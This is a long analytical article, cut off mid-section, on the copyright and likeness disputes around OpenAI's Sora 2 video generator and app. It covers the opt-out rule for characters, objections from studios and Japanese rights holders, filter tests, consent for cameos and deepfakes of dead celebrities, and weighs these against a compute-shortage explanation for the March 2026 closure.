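# Copyright and likeness disputes over Sora 2 and their part in its closure in March 2026

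## Sora 2, the rights it touched and three ways the disputes could have led to its closure

Sora 2 is an artificial intelligence model that makes short videos with sound from written descriptions. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025 together with Sora, a social app where people could make and share the videos. In October, film studios, Japanese publishers, performers and families of people who had died objected to videos showing copyrighted characters and real people. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and stop offering the model to outside developers. The company said it wanted to focus its staff and computers on fewer projects, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It is unclear how much the disputes contributed to the decision.

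### What a user could do

Sora 2 generated clips of about ten seconds from a typed prompt or a photo, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025). It also generated speech and sound effects to match the picture. A clip appeared in the app's feed only if the user posted it, and other users could then "remix" it by generating their own version.

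Sora 2 introduced a cameo feature that could put users into any scene after they made one short recording of their face and voice, which also verified their identity. In its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI promised that users would decide who else could use their likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice) and could withdraw permission at any time. In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI said it would block videos of real people who had not recorded a cameo. The company also restricted uploads of realistic photos of people and put a moving watermark on downloaded videos.

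So for real people the launch rules asked for consent in advance. Copyrighted characters got the opposite treatment. They could appear unless the rights holder objected, an opt-out rule that Barkin, in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, sets out. (A rights holder here is anyone who owns a copyright or controls the commercial use of a likeness.)

### Four products, all cut

People say "Sora" for several different things, and the differences matter for explaining the closure:

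- The model, Sora 2, is the software that turns a prompt into a video. A slower and more expensive version, Sora 2 Pro, gave better pictures.
- The app was the consumer product, on iPhones and on a website, with the feed and the cameo feature.
- The API was the interface through which other companies used the model inside their own software. OpenAI charged them 10 cents per second of video at the 720p resolution.
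- The ChatGPT feature was only a plan. In March 2026 Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to add Sora video generation to ChatGPT* relayed a report that OpenAI would build the model into its chatbot and keep the separate app as well.

OpenAI gave up the Sora app, the API and an unreleased video feature for ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 March that the company would shut down the products that used its video models and would not put video into ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026). Most of the public dispute concerned the app, but a good explanation of the closure also has to cover the API and the ChatGPT feature.

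The main dates follow. The API and editor dates come from TechInformed, and the final shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

- **30 September 2025:** OpenAI launches Sora 2 and the app, by invitation, in the United States and Canada.
- **6 October 2025:** The API opens.
- **October 2025:** The controversy over characters and real people breaks, and OpenAI starts to tighten its rules.
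- **December 2025:** Disney and OpenAI announce a licensing agreement.
- **12 March 2026:** OpenAI expands the API, with longer and sharper videos.
- **19 March 2026:** The app gets a video editor.
- **23 March 2026:** OpenAI publishes a new note on Sora's safeguards.
- **24 March 2026:** OpenAI announces the closure.
- **26 April 2026:** The app and website end.
- **24 September 2026:** The API ends.

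### Characters, faces and names

Three bodies of law come into the disputes, and they protect different things.

Copyright gives the creator of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform or distribute it. It can also protect a fictional character separately from the film or comic in which the character appears, if the character is "sufficiently distinctive". Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises a case in which a US district court applied this test to the studios' characters. In Barkin's example from Sora, a user put Ronald McDonald, the hamburger chain's clown, into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a court may award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed without proof of actual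 loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A video generator that could draw hundreds of famous characters therefore exposed its owner to potentially large damages, at least in theory.

Copyright does not cover a person's face, but the right of publicity, which exists under state law in the US, lets people control the commercial use of their identity. If a Sora user made an advertisement in which a living actor praised a drink the actor had never endorsed, the actor would have a clear claim. It is less clear whether the right covers a joke clip in a feed, because the clip advertises nothing. The same uncertainty used to apply to clips of dead people. California's law protects a person's identity for 70 years after death, but its older wording concerned merchandise and advertising, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws. It might not have covered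 a Sora clip of a dead comedian telling new jokes.

California had dealt with that gap before Sora 2 existed. AB 1836 forbids making or distributing a digital replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in an expressive audiovisual work without prior consent, subject to exceptions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). It took effect on 1 January 2025, and Wolff, in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*, puts the liability at $10,000 or more. An article from the New York State Bar Association describes a "deep divide" between California and New York, so the same clip of a dead singer could be lawful under one state's law and unlawful under the other's. OpenAI was criticized for deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of dead celebrities as well as living ones, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App*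 (2026).

Trademark law protects names and signs that identify who is behind a product, and a claim usually depends on whether another company's use is likely to confuse buyers. Cameo, a company that sells personalised messages from celebrities, sued over the name of Sora's cameo feature, and OpenAI renamed it "characters" after a court order. A company can resolve this kind of complaint by changing a name, but that would not resolve a complaint about the videos the model generates.

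### Why "the user made it" does not settle the matter

The person who asked for Ronald McDonald on a dating show may have infringed copyright. OpenAI's rules put responsibility on users by forbidding them to depict other people without permission. This fits the view that OpenAI only supplied the tool, like the maker of a video recorder. However, the rules don't bind studios or actors, who never agreed to them.

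A rights holder can also argue that the company itself made the copy, which is called direct infringement, because the user typed a sentence and the company's model drew the character on the company's computers. According to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, Disney and other studios made this argument in a lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney, and added claims of secondary liability (responsibility for someone else's infringement) in case the court decided that users were the "volitional actors". In the case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo, the studios alleged that the videos often contained details and costumes that were not in the prompt. The court refused to dismiss either the direct or the secondary claims. This early ruling decided that the studios had alleged enough to proceed, but did not decide who made the copy.

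Vicarious liability, one of two forms of secondary liability, applies when a company profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it does not know about the particular infringement. OpenAI scanned prompts before generating videos and scanned the videos afterwards, so it would have struggled to deny that it could supervise its users. Direct profit would have been harder for a rights holder to prove, because the app was free at first. An appeals court had already held that an internet provider charging a flat monthly fee did not profit directly from its customers' piracy.

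That provider was Cox Communications, and its case changed the other form, contributory infringement. Lower courts had held a company responsible if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Now a company must have intended the infringement, which a rights holder can show in only two ways: the company induced it, or offered a service tailored to it. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) concludes that an AI tool with substantial lawful uses gains a stronger defence, unless its maker promotes it for infringing ones. (MiniMax had put the studios' characters in its own advertisements, which is why the secondary claim against it got through.)

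The Court decided *Cox* on 25 March 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the closure, so any worry inside OpenAI about contributory liability before then would have been based on the older, stricter test. *Cox* also does not affect the direct claim. Midjourney has tried to use it only against the studios' secondary claims, and the parties were still arguing in late August, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

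A 1998 statute might also protect OpenAI. It shields online services from liability for material that users store on them, if the service removes infringing items on notice and bans repeat offenders. OpenAI promised to honour takedown requests in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). The statute defines such services broadly enough to include sites like YouTube, where users upload their own videos. It is much less clear whether it would cover a video that the host's own model generated.

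### Training is a separate question

Sora's training data raises a different legal question from the videos it produced. OpenAI's system card says only that the data included publicly available material from the internet and material from partners, users and staff. If the data included copyrighted films, OpenAI copied them whether or not any user asked for a famous character.

Barkin rightly separates copying to train a model from copying in the clips it produces. The main defence to both is fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. A company might persuade a court that training a model has a new purpose, and still lose over a clip that entertains people with the same character as the original film. Barkin thinks such clips became harder to defend after the Supreme Court's 2023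 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, because it is no longer enough that a commercial copy adds something new if it serves much the same purpose as the original. A clip that parodies the original still has a better chance of being fair use.

The remedies differ too. A filter that blocks images of Ronald McDonald reduces the risk from new videos, but neither a filter nor closing an app addresses copying that took place during training.

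### Three routes, and a rival explanation

The disputes could have contributed to the closure in three ways. These could all be true at once, even if OpenAI also closed Sora to use its computers for something else.

On the **direct route**, legal risk or pressure from rights holders would itself have been a reason to close Sora 2. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said at the launch that OpenAI was "opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases" (The Economic Times, *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app*, 2025). The best evidence for this route would be an internal document or an insider's account that names legal risk as a reason for the closure. A major lawsuit or court order shortly before 24 March would also support it, as would a closure limited to the parts that caused the disputes.

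Two facts about the API count against this route. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, says that the API rejected copyrighted characters and real people (some customers could apply for access to human likenesses), yet OpenAI closed it anyway. OpenAI also gave Sora's developers six months' notice, the minimum its *Deprecations* policy sets for generally available models unless "safety or compliance concerns" require less. Neither fact is decisive, because filters can fail and a fear of lawsuits over training would have extended to the API, which ran on the same models. But OpenAI would probably have closed the API faster if it had been in a hurry to escape liability.

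The disputes could have led to the closure by reducing use of the app. In this explanation, the restrictions that OpenAI imposed after the objections made the app less fun, and low use then led to the closure. MacRumors asserts the first step, saying that the new guardrails "killed some of the interest". If that is right, use should have fallen soon after each restriction, and faster than in comparable apps without such restrictions. A decline that began earlier would count against it, as would signs that people had simply got bored. The causes are hard to separate, because Engadget says that interest fell as users ran into limits on both the number and the kinds of videos they could make. The limits on kinds came at least partly from the disputes, while the limits on number point to the cost of computing.

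The second link needs separate evidence. Every extra video used processing time, so a more popular Sora would have cost OpenAI more to run. This route explains the closure only if OpenAI was willing to pay for a successful app but not for one that was losing users.

**Reputation** is one route by which the disputes could have led to the closure. According to PetaPixel, The Wall Street Journal placed the closure among steps to refocus on business customers and coding before a possible stock market listing. A company preparing to list might well want to drop a product that people associated with fake videos of dead celebrities. Statements from executives, investors or advisers that Sora had become an embarrassment would support this explanation. A planned listing alone would not, because investors also dislike products that lose money. The safeguards note of 23 March is weak evidence against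 both this route and the direct one. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes it as a new overview of the app's protections, which is an odd thing to publish the day before abandoning the app over its harms. But large companies often keep such decisions to a few people, and the staff who wrote the note may not have known.

**The rival explanation** is that OpenAI was short of compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, and had better uses for it. Axios reported that all the leading AI companies faced this shortage and that Sora used a lot of compute. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's processing resources before the announcement to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud. It adds that the Sora team had proposed training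 another video model for ChatGPT, but the company balked at the cost. A compute shortage would also easily explain the end of the API and the unreleased ChatGPT feature. Records of when the chips were moved and who asked for them would further support this explanation. Evidence that OpenAI had spare capacity, or that it kept products that were just as costly and unprofitable but had no trouble with rights holders, would weaken it.

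Even a severe chip shortage explains only why OpenAI had to cut something, not why it closed Sora. It could have made Sora smaller, raised its price or taken the chips from another project. The disputes might still have influenced that choice by making Sora the easiest project to give up.

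## Copyrighted characters: the objections and OpenAI's change of rule

The dispute over characters began on 29 September 2025, the day before Sora 2 came out, when The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's plan for the opt-out rule. Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025). OpenAI had begun telling talent agencies and film studios about the rule only the previous week.

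Opting out took a lot of work. Jackson reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (2025) that OpenAI would not accept a single request covering everything a studio or artist owned. According to Barkin, rights holders had to use a form to ask OpenAI to block a particular character or deal with a particular video. A publisher with many characters would have had to list them all and then keep watching the feed for any it had missed. Barkin adds that smaller creators may have heard nothing from the company. Some might have learned of the rule only by finding their own characters in somebody's video.

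Disney opted out straight away, and users soon found that the app would not generate Darth Vader or Mickey Mouse, according to Gizmodo. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* quotes a letter in which Disney told OpenAI to exclude all its works, a blanket request that the process didn't allow. Disney added that copyright law did not require it to opt out to keep its rights.

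### What users made in the first week

404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes the videos a reporter saw on first opening the app: Pikachu stealing Poké Balls from a pharmacy, SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler, Charizard signing the Declaration of Independence, and a convincing scene from a nonexistent episode of *The Simpsons*. Japanese characters were common. The Japan Times mentions *One Piece*, *Dragon Ball Z* and a widely shared clip in which a generated Sam Altman watches Pokémon in a field and says he hopes Nintendo won't sue. According to TechStory, CNBC ran its own test and got Patrick Star, Pikachu and characters from *The Simpsons*.

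Copyrighted characters were very common in Sora videos, judging by similar accounts from several people who opened the app separately in its first days. Nobody seems to have published a count, so their share of all videos is unclear. 404 Media called them the app's apparent main use, but that was one reporter's impression of one feed, whose videos the app had chosen.

Sora 2 was already refusing requests for Disney's best-known characters, so the claim on the legal blog TechnoLlama that the app arrived with practically no copyright filters is slightly overstated. But Disney's opt-out did not keep its films out of the feed, where a 404 Media reporter saw a fake version of *Star Wars*.

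### Why rights holders rejected the rule

Mark Lemley, the Stanford law professor who had warned of lawsuits at the launch, gave a stronger warning a few days later in CNBC's *Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). He said that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". He also raised the issue of control. A singer would not want videos in which she appears to say things she never said, and the owner of a cartoon character has a similar interest. The SpongeBob speech, for example, wouldn't replace an episode of the programme for anyone, but the character's owner would hardly have approved it.

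The Economic Times reported Lemley's launch-day warning alongside a settlement of at least $1.5 billion by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had trained them on pirated books. The settlement gives a sense of how expensive a copyright case against an AI company can become, but it is little help in judging OpenAI's chances in a case over a SpongeBob clip, because the Anthropic case was about where the training data came from.

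On 6 October the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big American studios, publicly objected. Its members include Disney, Netflix, Paramount, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said that infringing videos had proliferated on Sora and across social media. He argued that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, "not rightsholders'", and called for "immediate and decisive action". The statement contained no threat to sue and no demand that OpenAI withdraw Sora.

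There is a good practical argument for Rivkin's position. OpenAI sees every prompt and every finished video, while a studio sees only what users publish, so it can't report private clips. Once a clip has spread to other websites, blocking the character in Sora doesn't remove the copies.

OpenAI could argue that it needs help from rights holders too. That would be a reason to ask them to help with the filters, but it doesn't explain why a character should be available to everyone until its owner complains. The difficulty for OpenAI is that US copyright does not depend on registration, so there is no complete list of protected characters against which a company could check a prompt. YouTube faced a version of this problem. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* describes how early YouTube was full of infringing videos until a lawsuit pushed it to fingerprint uploads, and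 suggests that Sora could mature in the same way.

The opt-out rule fits badly with copyright law for a more basic reason, which is that the owner's right is exclusive. A company that wants to use a work normally asks first, and silence does not count as a yes. Jason Bloom, a copyright litigator, made this point in Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI's Copyright Gamble* (2025), calling the arrangement unusual. An opt-out also works only for the future, so a block by OpenAI would not undo an earlier infringement.

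Fair use could justify the launch rule, because OpenAI needs no permission for a clip that is fair use, and letting owners opt out is then more than the law requires. Barkin thinks OpenAI probably believed this. But fair use depends on the particular clip, and the rule treated a sharp parody of *South Park* the same way as a straight imitation of an episode. Steven Stein, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that the Sora videos did what studios had already sued Midjourney for doing.

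### OpenAI's defence and Altman's post

OpenAI defended its existing opt-out rule. It told NPR (2025) that it knew copyrighted material was appearing in Sora and felt that allowing it gave users more freedom. Varun Shetty, its head of media partnerships, said people wanted to use the "stories, characters, and worlds they love", and that OpenAI saw "new opportunities for creators to deepen their connection with the fans". He promised that OpenAI would block characters at their owners' request and respond to takedown requests.

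Altman announced the change on Friday 3 October, three days after the launch, in a blog post called *Sora update #1*. He wrote that OpenAI would soon give rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", which would be "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". Altman said many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all". He said OpenAI would apply the same standard to everyone and let rights holders decide. He also warned that some "edge cases" would get past the filters, and praised Japan in particular, saying he was struck by how attached users were to Japanese work.

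Altman also wrote in the post that users were generating far more videos per person than OpenAI had expected, often for tiny audiences, and that the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation". He proposed to share some of the revenue with rights holders who wanted users to generate their characters. He gave no percentage and no date beyond "very soon", and said that working out the exact arrangement would take trial and error.

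Altman was worried about the cost of Sora in the week when its copyrighted characters were causing the most trouble, while the app was at the top of Apple's App Store. The cost problem, which matters for the later closure, therefore began before the restrictions.

Altman announced the change before the Motion Picture Association's statement and the Japanese protests, which people often present as the pressure that forced OpenAI to back down. He attributed the change to feedback from "users, rightsholders, and other interested groups". Only the earlier objections could have influenced him: private complaints from rights holders and three days of bad press. Rivkin was responding to Altman's promise when he complained that OpenAI had only said it would "soon" offer more control.

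### Did OpenAI plan to back down?

Some critics thought OpenAI had launched with the opt-out rule to get attention, planning to retreat afterwards. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, accused the company of "highly orchestrated gaslighting" to maximise media coverage, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have been testing how people would react if copyright infringement became normal. "It was absolutely not a press stunt," OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law. He said the company had consulted rights holders before and after the release in a "thoughtful, deliberative process".

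Creative Bloq reports that Altman suggested he had not expected so much controversy. The scale may have surprised him, but OpenAI can't have been surprised by the legal question. Altman wrote that the company had discussed these matters at length before the launch, and OpenAI had told the studios about the rule in advance. It was also already defending several copyright suits and had a legal department of roughly 90 lawyers.

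OpenAI released Sora 2 knowing that studios might sue. The same risk is therefore somewhat less likely to have led the company to close Sora six months later, when its filters were much stricter. To explain the closure, the risk would need to have grown since the release, for example because a rights holder had threatened a particular lawsuit.

### An opt-in rule or a set of filters?

Bloomberg Law says Altman announced a switch to an "opt-in" framework, but his words were less definite. He used "opt-in" for the existing rule on people's faces and said the rule for characters would be similar. He did not say what the app would do with a character whose owner had said nothing. It should refuse to generate that character under an opt-in rule, but would still generate it under an opt-out rule with better controls.

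Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute tried the app about 48 hours after the launch. It blocked his request for Batman at a baseball game and then one for Harry Potter, even though the feed was still full of Nintendo characters, *South Park* and *Star Wars*. OpenAI was therefore blocking some non-Disney characters before Altman's post, while leaving up videos that users had already made. Users couldn't tell from a refusal whether the character's owner had objected or OpenAI had acted on its own.

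OpenAI added more filters on 3 October, according to TheWrap, and The Decoder reported that the app now blocked prompts containing terms such as "South Park". By 8 October the app was also refusing characters that nobody owns. In 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*, a reporter asked for Dracula in Paris and received a message that the video might break rules on "similarity to third-party content". The app also refused Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, whose early versions are in the public domain. Dracula has no owner who could have opted out, so by then the filter was blocking more than the characters named in complaints.

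The system wasn't completely opt-in either. After OpenAI added new filters, TheWrap's reporter easily generated a dancing Godzilla and a chase with the TIE fighters from *Star Wars*. Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, had told OpenAI to exclude everything it owned, but a filter that recognises Darth Vader may not recognise his spaceships.

OpenAI seems to have moved towards an opt-in rule, which it enforced with imperfect filters. It told API customers in its developer guide that the model would reject copyrighted characters, and mentioned no need for the owner to complain first. Disney later negotiated a licence that would have let users generate more than 200 of its characters, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*. That is how an opt-in rule should work. But OpenAI does not seem to have published a date on which the default changed for every character, and the default may never have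 changed in practice for obscure characters that the filters didn't recognise.

### How well the filters worked

There is little evidence about Sora itself. TheWrap's test involved one reporter and a handful of prompts. TheWrap also reported, citing a person familiar with Warner Bros. Discovery, that the company had told OpenAI that characters from *Rick and Morty* were appearing despite the guardrails. These reports show that the filters let some copyrighted characters through in the first week, but not how often this happened or whether OpenAI later fixed it.

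*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) examines 254 comments under 41 Sora videos. Some users found the moderation inconsistent or hard to understand. Others discussed how to avoid it, while many discouraged people from misusing images of real people. The study covered only videos with at least ten comments and excluded very short remarks, so it shows the kinds of complaints users made but can't be used to estimate how often moderation failed.

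A proper test is available only for still images. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image generators in March 2026, using 1,809 prompts that covered 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Two of the generators were OpenAI's, but neither was Sora. The researchers measured how often each generator refused a prompt, and how often it produced an image that a second AI model judged to contain a recognisable character, celebrity or logo.

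Refusal rates varied widely. Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1% of prompts, and one of Amazon's refused about 50%. All 14 generators produced something recognisable, most of them for between 30% and 45% of all prompts. On average, the generators refused superheroes and villains most often. They refused Western and East Asian subjects at similar rates, so this test provides no evidence that companies protected Hollywood's characters better than Japan's.

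The 30% to 45% range is rough, because the model that judged the images was right only about 68% of the time on a labelled set. The refusal rates don't have this problem, because the researchers took them from the error codes that the services returned. The researchers also work for Sony, which owns a film studio and has an interest in the result. Sora makes videos, which add movement, sound and many more frames in which a character might appear, so it could have done better or worse.

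Even so, in March 2026, when OpenAI closed Sora, it was normal across the industry for filters to let some protected characters through. Neither OpenAI nor its competitors could have promised the studios that no protected character would ever appear. If OpenAI closed Sora because its filters were unreliable, it must have judged that risk differently from the companies that kept selling image generators with the same fault.

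### Japan's objections

On 6 October, the same day as the Motion Picture Association's statement, Japan's Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to take measures against copyright infringement. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reported that Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for intellectual property strategy, disclosed the request four days later, and that OpenAI had said it would take preventive measures. Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content* reported that Kiuchi called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures".

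The government had no legal basis for the request, according to heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*. The Decoder reports that Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and member of parliament for the ruling party, suggested that if violations continued, the government could turn to Article 16 of Japan's new AI Promotion Act, which allows the state to investigate AI systems. An investigation would have embarrassed OpenAI, but the power to investigate would not by itself have let the government ban Sora 2.

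The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), a trade body that promotes Japanese entertainment abroad and fights piracy, followed with a letter on 27 October. Its members include Studio Ghibli, Toei and Toho. CODA said that a large portion of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content, and concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on that content. It also objected to the opt-out rule, saying that Japanese law generally requires prior permission to use a copyrighted work and has no system under which a user can escape liability because the owner objected only afterwards.

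CODA had a stronger case about the videos than about training. Japanese law lets companies copy works for machine learning without permission in many cases, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works. That may be why CODA said only that the copying "may constitute" infringement where, as with Sora 2, the model reproduces specific works. If a court accepted this argument, the videos' resemblance to existing works would help prove that the training was unlawful too.

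CODA made only two requests in the letter: that OpenAI not train on its members' works without permission, and that it respond "sincerely" when members complained about particular videos. Gizmodo's *A Trade Group That Includes Studio Ghibli Just Slapped OpenAI* remarked on how mild this was. Four days later, 17 publishers and the Japan Cartoonists Association issued a blunter joint statement. According to Mateo's *18 Anime, Manga Companies Publish Joint Statement Criticizing Use of Generative AI*, they asked for an opt-in rule, openness about training data and payment for rights holders who agreed to take part, and said they would take legal action if necessary. Nintendo, widely expected to be the fiercest, issued a general statement on infringement and AI that did not address Sora 2 directly, according to the games site mxdwn.

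The publishers were still asking for an opt-in rule four weeks after Altman had supposedly granted one. CODA, too, described Sora as an opt-out system, citing media reports. Perhaps OpenAI had not explained the new rule to the companies Altman had praised, or perhaps they had heard about it and still found their characters in the feed.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply to CODA's letter. In November, Gulf News' *Studio Ghibli-backed group urge OpenAI to halt AI training on their content* noted that neither side had made details of any discussions public. In its *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the "Sora2" Service*, dated 1 April 2026, CODA said it had continued to share information about infringements with OpenAI and discuss how to protect its members' rights. OpenAI told CODA about the closure on 27 March, three days after telling the public.

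The Japanese original of that notice, CODA's *OpenAI 社から「Sora2」サービス終了に関する報告を受領* (2026), calls the closure a *kugiri*, which is closer to "juncture" or "stopping point". The English version, an automatic translation, calls it "a milestone in these efforts", which sounds like a claim of victory. CODA reported no reason for the closure from OpenAI and did not say that its own pressure had brought it about. It had a strong incentive to say so if OpenAI had given it grounds, so its silence is modest evidence against the view that its pressure led directly to the closure. However, OpenAI might have kept such a reason to itself.

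The case for a link rests mainly on CODA's first request, which concerned training. OpenAI could answer complaints about Pikachu with a filter, but a filter could not satisfy that request, and the talks were apparently still going on when Sora closed. Yet CODA, the publishers and the Motion Picture Association wanted permission, payment and better controls, and none of them asked OpenAI to shut Sora down in these statements. OpenAI began to change its rule on characters within three days of the launch, which shows that objections could make it act quickly. The closure came almost six months later, and the public record of the dispute over characters contains no new demand or threat that would explain the timing.

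## Real people: complaints, tests of safeguards and restrictions

Living people, unlike the owners of cartoon characters, had an opt-in rule from the day Sora 2 came out. Performers complained because the consent system sometimes failed, and families of the dead because it did not cover their relatives.

### How the consent system worked

A user who wanted to appear in videos first recorded a cameo. This required video of their face from several angles and a sample of their speech, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. Users also had to follow a series of instructions, which Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) describes as a protection against impersonation. This liveness check was meant to confirm that a living person was in front of the camera and not a photo or an old clip of somebody else. The recording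 also served as OpenAI's evidence that the person shown had agreed.

The user then decided who else could use the likeness. The settings on OpenAI's *Characters* page were "only me", people the user approved, mutual followers, and everyone. Users could also add standing instructions, such as never to show them in political videos or always to show them in a felt hat. Some celebrities took part willingly, including the YouTuber and boxer Jake Paul, according to Fortune (2025).

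People also had some control over the finished videos. The app notified them when somebody used their likeness, and OpenAI promised to show them every video they were in, including drafts the maker had not posted. They could delete any of these videos or withdraw their permission. Once OpenAI had renamed the feature "characters", it also blocked downloads of drafts, so the person shown had a chance to delete a video before it left the app.

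This was a fairly careful design, but people agreed to the use of their faces in general, without seeing the scenes. Some women who had opened their cameos to others found themselves in sexual fetish videos that contained no nudity, according to Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), which relies on a Business Insider report. A nudity filter would miss such videos. The women could delete the videos only after somebody had made them, and they had to keep checking for more.

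### The exception for the dead

OpenAI exempted "historical figures" from its consent rule, and it counted dead celebrities among them. According to *Dream machine* (2026), The Hollywood Reporter pointed out the exemption in the app's first days, when people still treated it as a feature. An NPR report on WBHM's site lists Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X among the people users put into fake footage.

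A dead person can't record a cameo, so OpenAI could not simply extend the rule to them. It could have banned videos of dead people or asked their estates (the heirs or companies that control their rights) for permission, but at first it did neither.

In its defence, OpenAI said that people have "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. The argument has some merit, since nobody needs permission from Kennedy's family to write a play about him, and requiring it would give heirs a veto over how others portray the past. But a Sora clip, unlike a play, can be mistaken for a recording. OpenAI's later rule also had little to do with the value of the speech, because an estate could block even a respectful history lesson, and a cruel joke would be allowed if nobody objected.

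### The families' complaints

Robin Williams, the comedian and actor who died in 2014, appeared in so many of the early videos that his daughter Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending them to her. She called them "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs" made from people's lives, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). The comedian George Carlin's family also objected. Bernice King, the daughter of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr., publicly agreed with Zelda Williams and wrote "Please stop."

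On 8 October, OpenAI told Axios that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use their likeness, but did not explain how recent a death had to be. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* treats this as a change of position, since the company had previously allowed videos of dead celebrities without such a condition. The Williams family could probably use the new rule, but the King family probably could not, because King died in 1968.

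Videos of King kept spreading. Some showed him stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police, and others played on racial stereotypes. On 16 October (*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, 2025), OpenAI and the estate issued a joint statement. They acknowledged that some users had made disrespectful depictions, and said that OpenAI had "paused" videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures (quoted in Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*). By calling it a pause, OpenAI left itself free to allow videos of King again later.

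The statement also dropped the general rule's condition that the person had died recently. OpenAI now said that "authorized representatives or estate owners" could ask it to exclude a person, according to CP24 (2025). Futurism calls this a further retreat.

The rule was still opt-out, and PC Gamer objected that protecting people only on request leaves out anyone whose family doesn't know about Sora or has no representative. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in a Miami law review, adds that most of the damage from the King videos had occurred by the time OpenAI acted.

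Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that OpenAI might face "little legal downside" in waiting for complaints, because laws on publicity and defamation vary between states and may not cover deepfakes. She may underestimate the legal risk in California, where the law on digital replicas of the dead had already taken effect. But if she is broadly right, OpenAI had more to fear from bad publicity than from legal action by estates. That would also explain why a complaint from the King family, whose name carries great moral weight in the US, led to a joint statement, while a spokesperson announced the 8 October rule by email.

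### Bryan Cranston, the union and the agencies

OpenAI's rules barred Sora users from depicting living people without their consent. During the first weeks, users still generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the actor known for *Breaking Bad*, who had not consented. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents about 160,000 American performers and media workers.

United Talent Agency, the Hollywood agency that represents Cranston, had already called the use of its clients' likenesses without consent or payment "exploitation, not innovation", and Creative Artists Agency had issued a similar warning, according to MPR News (2025).

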